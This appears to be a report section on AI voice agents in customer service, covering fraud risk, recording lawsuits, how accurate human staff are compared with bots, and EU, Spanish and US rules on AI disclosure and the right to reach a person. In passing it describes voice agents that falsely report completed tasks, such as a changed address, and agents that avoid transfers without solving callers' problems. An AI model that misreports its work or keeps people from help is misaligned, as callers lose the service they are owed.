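Fraudsters try to deceive voice agents, as they have long done with human representatives. A voice agent does not get tired or flustered, but any weakness it has is present on every call, and a fraudster can easily try many times. Companies can reduce the damage by leaving identity checks and permissions to ordinary software with fixed rules, limiting repeated attempts, and having a person review large payments or changes to contact details.

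Stricter checks also turn away real customers. Suppose one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, and a new check stops 90% of impostors but also 10% of genuine callers. It turns away about 111 customers for every impostor it stops. Customers whom the agent mishears are more likely to fail a spoken check. A check with these error rates is acceptable only if the people who fail it can quickly reach a representative who can identify them another way.

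### What regulators have done

New York City has proposed rules for businesses whose automated customer service offers no specified route to human help. The city would presume that such a business was engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice unless the business showed otherwise, according to the Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. This would make enforcement easier, because the city would not have to prove that any particular customer lost money.

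The proposal would also require businesses to count the interactions that ended without a transfer to a person, and those in which the customer had already used the system within the previous 72 hours. The second figure is close to a repeat-call rate, and could reveal an agent that avoids transfers without solving customers' problems. The blog's author, Markus Brinsa, points out that the logs still would not show whether the person who took over corrected the charge or returned the promised call.

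California limited private suits under its privacy act in 2026, though less than businesses had hoped. Early drafts of SB 690 would have exempted recording for a "commercial business purpose" from the act, which could have ended most of the suits against suppliers. According to Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026), the final version leaves sections 631, 632 and 632.7 unchanged. It only stops private plaintiffs from suing over devices that log who contacted whom, and gives that power to the state's attorney general. GovBuddy's *SB 690* lists the bill as signed. Taylor, Ambriz and the other suits can therefore continue.

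Neither measure is a penalty for harming a caller. The searches did not cover fines or orders from consumer, financial or telecoms regulators, so these regulators may have issued some in 2025 and 2026.

### Why so many of the cases concern recording

The money at stake helps explain which harms reach court. Moffatt filed without a lawyer, pursued the airline for almost 15 months and received C$812. A recording suit can cover thousands of callers at $5,000 a violation, and plaintiffs don't have to show what any caller lost. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to look for unlawful recording than for false completions, even if false completions do callers more harm.

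Many disputes also end without a ruling. Daniel Padilla sued Domino's and ConverseNow in October 2024, alleging that the companies used customers' calls to train the voice agent, and dropped the case on 29 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino’s Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025). Taylor filed her suit the next day. A plaintiff can withdraw because the case is weak, another court looks more promising or the company has paid. Companies often keep payments to individuals confidential, so nobody can tell from the court files how many callers have received compensation.

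Databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap, because they draw largely on press reports. Journalists are more likely to cover a stroke patient who cannot book an appointment than a parcel sent to an old address. The number of entries also depends on how much journalists write about AI in a given year. As with the company cases, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these entries.

### How often human representatives get it wrong

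Harm from voice agents is an argument against using them only if human agents would do better. Auditors have measured how well human agents avoid one kind of error, giving wrong information, and found that they do poorly.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes 167 test calls to the agency between February and May 2025. The auditors asked general questions that did not depend on any taxpayer's account.

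| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

If the auditors divided the calls evenly, each row is based on about 56 calls, and the 17% figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Even at the top of that range, about three in four answers on individual taxes would have been wrong. The average call took 50 minutes, including a wait of almost 33 minutes. The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

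Part of the cause may be how the agency judges its staff, since accuracy made up less than 9% of a representative's performance score. Containment targets for voice agents also give little weight to accuracy.

The auditors also tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, which was right about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). That is about twice the staff's score of 17% on individual taxes but well below their score on benefits and business taxes. The comparison is fair only if the questions were equally hard. Charlie also works in text and follows fixed rules, so its score is weak evidence of how a current voice agent would perform. The experts in the article consider it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its employees struggle to answer accurately. Their caution makes sense if staff and software would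 rely on the same unclear guidance, but if the main problem is training or time pressure, a well-built agent might beat 17% quite easily.

Mistakes by people and by software also spread differently. A representative who misunderstands a rule misinforms only their own callers, and someone who rings back may reach a colleague who knows better. An AI agent with a wrong passage in its knowledge base may repeat the error to everyone who asks, including those who ring back. But one correction can fix the error for every later caller, while retraining thousands of representatives takes much longer. Air Canada noted its chatbot's error for correction after Moffatt complained.

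An organisation could compare its voice agent with its staff by repeating the Canadian auditors' test. Callers would ask both the same general questions, and reviewers would grade written versions of the answers without knowing their source. Some callers should have strong accents or speech disabilities, and reviewers should count a caller who never gets through as a failure for whichever side was handling the call.

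## Legal duties to disclose AI and to offer a person

A caller's right to know that they are talking to an AI, or to reach a person, depends on where they live. Since August 2026, EU law has required voice agents to disclose that they are AI, but it gives callers no general right to a human representative. Spain has created such a right, and companies there must comply by 28 December 2026. In the United States, a bill that would require both disclosure and access to a person nationwide was still in committee in June 2026.

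### Disclosure in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The date caused some confusion because separate duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start the same day. The EU postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 but left Article 50 unchanged apart from one narrow exception, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin.

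The exception is for the machine-readable marks that providers must put in synthetic audio and other generated content. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add them (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The marks are meant for software, so they are little use to someone on the phone.

Article 50(1) is the important part for callers. It requires providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system or market one under their own name, to design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider would be unwise to rely on that exemption for a fluent voice agent, since Invoca's survey suggests that many people mistake AI for a person.

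The Act does not prescribe wording for the greeting or a way to measure compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The European Commission has published guidelines, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Article 50 also covers emotion recognition systems. A company whose agent analyses callers' voices for anger, for example to decide when to transfer a call, must tell callers that it does so. Software that analyses only the transcript probably falls outside this rule, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as the sound of a voice.

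Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not give callers who learn they are talking to an AI a right to speak to a person. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 creates a narrow right of this kind for financial services sold at a distance. Consumers using an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The Commission has been preparing a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would be an obvious place to extend that right.

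### Spain's three-minute limit

Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre*, is much more specific. The official gazette (BOE) published it in December 2025. It came into force the next day, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026). The law's binding provision sets this 12-month period, although its preamble gives six months.

The law covers companies that supply water or energy, or that provide passenger transport, postal, telecoms or financial services. It also covers other consumer businesses that had at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. Foreign companies that sell in Spain have to comply, and so do companies that outsource their phone lines. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first.

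A company covered by the law can't make an automated system its only form of customer service. If a bot answers the phone, the caller must be able to ask for a person at any moment, starting with the greeting. The person must respond in real time and identify themselves. The company must guarantee that 95% of these requests get an answer "de media, en un plazo inferior a tres minutos" (on average, in less than three minutes).

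The limit can be read in two ways because it combines a percentage with an average. Suppose 100 callers ask for a person, and 60 of them wait one minute, 35 wait six minutes and five wait half an hour. The average wait for the quickest 95 is 2.8 minutes, so the company meets the three-minute limit if it applies to that average. If 95 callers must each wait less than three minutes, the company fails, because only 60 did.

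Call-backs are unlikely to satisfy Spanish law, which requires a real-time response. It allows a later call only when a dissatisfied customer asks for a supervisor and none is free within three minutes, and a supervisor must then call back the same working day. The US Social Security Administration's practice of counting call-backs as zero-minute waits would therefore probably not be allowed in Spain.

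A similar limit applies to incoming calls in general. A voice agent that picks up within a second can meet it, provided that callers can explain why they are ringing and ask for a person. The limit for reaching a person is harder to meet, but it runs only from when the caller asks. If the agent mishears the request, the company may have no record of it. An agent that waits for repeated requests before it transfers anyone, as in the *Evidence-in-the-Loop* design, would be hard to defend under this law.

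To prove that they comply, most companies must evaluate their service every year, hire an accredited auditor to check the measurements, and publish the results on their websites. The auditor must confirm that each measurement is within 5% of its true value. If that means 5% of the true value, a company that answers 91% of requests in time could report 95% and still pass the audit (91 × 1.05 = 95.6). Breaches carry the penalties in Spain's general consumer law. The audit and penalty rules don't apply to financial companies, which have their own supervisors.

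A company could meet the three-minute limit with staff who answer at once but can't change an order. The law partly guards against this by requiring suitable training and by letting dissatisfied callers ask for a supervisor during the same call.

The law also gives callers better evidence of what happened. On request, the company must provide a receipt showing the content, date and time of the call. If the caller consents, the company must also record the call and explain how to get the recording. It must keep the recording at least until it has told the customer the outcome. This leaves a gap when an agent wrongly says it has changed a customer's address, because the company could argue that it has reported an outcome and no longer has to keep the recording.

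### Callers who can't use an ordinary voice line

Spain's law requires phone service to be accessible. Deaf customers can choose between instant messaging and a system such as sign-language video interpretation. Information about the service must also be available by messaging and video call for people with cerebral palsy who can't speak or who have dysarthria. These alternatives matter because speech recognisers perform badly on severely dysarthric speech.

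Disabled callers and those aged 65 or over must get priority on the phone. The law presumes that customers are vulnerable if they say they are, and people who design or manage automated systems need training in accessibility. But callers whom the voice agent can't understand may be unable to claim priority or ask for a person. Many of them would be helped by a greeting that lets them press a key to reach a human representative.

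### Proposals in the United States

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would apply to any business that serves US consumers, whatever its size. A business that uses AI for customer service would have to say so at the start of each call. It would also have to tell callers that they can ask for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States, if possible by saying a word such as "agent".

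The bill doesn't define "immediately". Every year, each business would certify to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, whether it had complied. The agency would treat a breach as a violation of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties. The duties would start a year after the bill became law and apply only to for-profit businesses, so the phone bots of the Social Security Administration and the tax authority would be exempt.

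In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2495 (119th) Bill Overview*. The House of Representatives also has a version. Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposes related rules for phone, cable and satellite television companies that use foreign call centres. They would have to tell customers at the start of a call that it is being handled abroad, and transfer them to a US centre on request. The wait could be no longer than for calls that go straight to a US centre. Companies would also report their transfers, waiting times and dropped calls to the FCC.

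The proposal doesn't give callers a right to switch from an AI to a person, and the FCC says it is not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically. The proposal could encourage automation, because the FCC suggests limiting foreign centres to 30% of calls, and a company above that limit could hire Americans or give the calls to a voice agent. A brief news search found no final rule.

An older FCC rule requires cable television operators to answer calls, including transferred ones, within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time under normal conditions. They don't have to buy equipment or run surveys to measure this unless complaints show a clear failure. In Spain, companies must measure their waiting times even if nobody complains.

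State laws on disclosure vary. Texas's 2025 AI law requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and has a similar rule for healthcare, but it does not impose a general disclosure duty on private retailers. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it if a customer clearly asks, and some licensed professions have stricter duties.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | What the caller gets | Measure and penalty |
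|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI that talks to people | Notice of AI by the start of the conversation | No set measure; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force; companies must adapt by 28 December | Essential services and large companies | A person on request, at any point | 95% of requests in under three minutes on average; consumer-law penalties |
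| Keep Call Centers in America bill | In committee at last report, June 2026 | Businesses serving US consumers | Notice of AI at the start; immediate transfer to a person in the US | Yearly certification; federal civil penalties |
| FCC proposal | No final rule found | Phone, cable and satellite TV companies | Notice of a foreign call centre at the start; transfer to the US | Reports to the FCC; no specific fine proposed |

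### The same request in Madrid and in Texas

Suppose a customer in Madrid and another in Texas call the same large retailer about a parcel. The voice agent mishears each customer's new house number, and both customers ask to speak to a person.

In Madrid, the agent should already have disclosed that it is an AI. Once the Spanish deadline passes on 28 December, it must also accept the customer's request for a person, even if it could have corrected the number itself. If nobody is free, the retailer can't cut the call off because the wait is too long. But a 20-minute wait doesn't by itself break the law, because the limit on waiting times applies to the retailer's calls as a whole. The customer can ask for a receipt and agree to a recording, which would help if the parcel still goes to the wrong house.

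In Texas, neither the state's AI law nor any federal rule described here requires the retailer to disclose the AI or transfer the call, so the agent could keep offering to help until the customer hangs up. Claiming to be human or promising a transfer that never comes would be riskier, because US consumer law prohibits deceptive practices. If the Senate bill became law, the retailer would have to offer a person in the greeting and transfer the customer immediately.

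### Arguments over a right to a person

The main argument for a right to speak to a person is that callers need a way out when the AI agent fails. The stroke patient stuck with an AI receptionist couldn't simply choose another phone line. This right also makes it harder for a company to meet a containment target by frustrating callers until they give up.

Supporters' evidence is mostly about customer service in general. The preamble to Spain's law argues that better customer service would prevent many complaints to the authorities, and cites the national ombudsman's report for 2020. The preamble also describes people calling repeatedly and getting conflicting answers from untrained staff. These problems are a good reason to improve customer service, but putting more callers through to the same staff would not correct the staff's failures. The test calls to Canada's tax agency revealed a similar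 problem.

In the United States, supporters of a bipartisan call-centre bill also want to protect jobs. *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, quotes the Communications Workers of America, a union that backs the bill partly because of the threat it sees from AI. CBS News' *New bill aims to protect American call center jobs and consumers* reports that about 70% of Americans find automated phone systems more frustrating than human support. That figure probably includes old phone menus, so Gartner's finding that most customers consider it essential to be able to reach a human is more relevant.

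Opponents argue that a right to be transferred to a person would raise costs and make everyone wait longer. Crenshaw (2026), in *FCC Call Center Comments Filed*, makes this case for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber says the right would lengthen calls, require duplicate staff and make customers repeat themselves, especially if every call began by announcing it. It also says that the FCC's evidence is outdated and that the agency has no authority over call centres.

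The Chamber objects to transfers from foreign to US staff, partly because American salaries can be more than 20 times those in some other countries. The extra salary cost would not arise if an AI could transfer callers to staff in any country. The Chamber also says many providers find that their overseas centres resolve problems at least as well as domestic ones, but it gives no figures.

The worry about queues is still reasonable. Suppose an AI agent can solve 60 of 100 calls and transfers the other 40. If the greeting offers a person and half of the 60 callers accept, staff take 70 calls instead of 40, an increase of 75%. Half is plausible because about half the people in Kagan and colleagues' text-chat test chose a person over an equally good bot. Staff workload would rise by less than 75%, since the added calls are the easy ones, but queues would grow if the company didn't hire more staff.

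However, customers may be more willing to start with the AI if they know they can switch to a person at any time, as reluctant customers' answers in Gartner's survey suggest. Announcing this option at the start of a call could therefore increase or reduce the number of calls that reach staff.

Industry analysts warn that the Senate bill could create more problems than it solves, according to *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025). One likely practical problem is that the bill makes no exception for calls outside business hours. A dentist whose AI receptionist books appointments at night would need a person in the United States on standby, or would have to go back to voicemail, which helps callers less.

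Spain avoids this for most small businesses by exempting them, and it ties customer service hours to a company's business hours. But for online sales, those hours last as long as customers can place orders, so a large web shop that never closes would seem to need human representatives day and night. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.4 full-time employees on a 38-hour week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

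A narrower right to a person could apply only after the AI agent has failed once, or only to urgent matters such as fraud and medical appointments. This would keep most easy calls with the AI, but the company would decide what counts as a failure or as urgent. A right that depends only on the caller asking is easier to enforce, because an inspector can hear the request on a recording.

Neither side cites a measurement of what happens when callers gain this right, but Spain could soon provide one. The first full year under Spain's new rules will be 2027, and companies must have their evaluations ready for inspection by the end of March 2028. Researchers could then place test calls to companies just above and just below the law's size limits and compare how often callers reach a person and get their problem solved.
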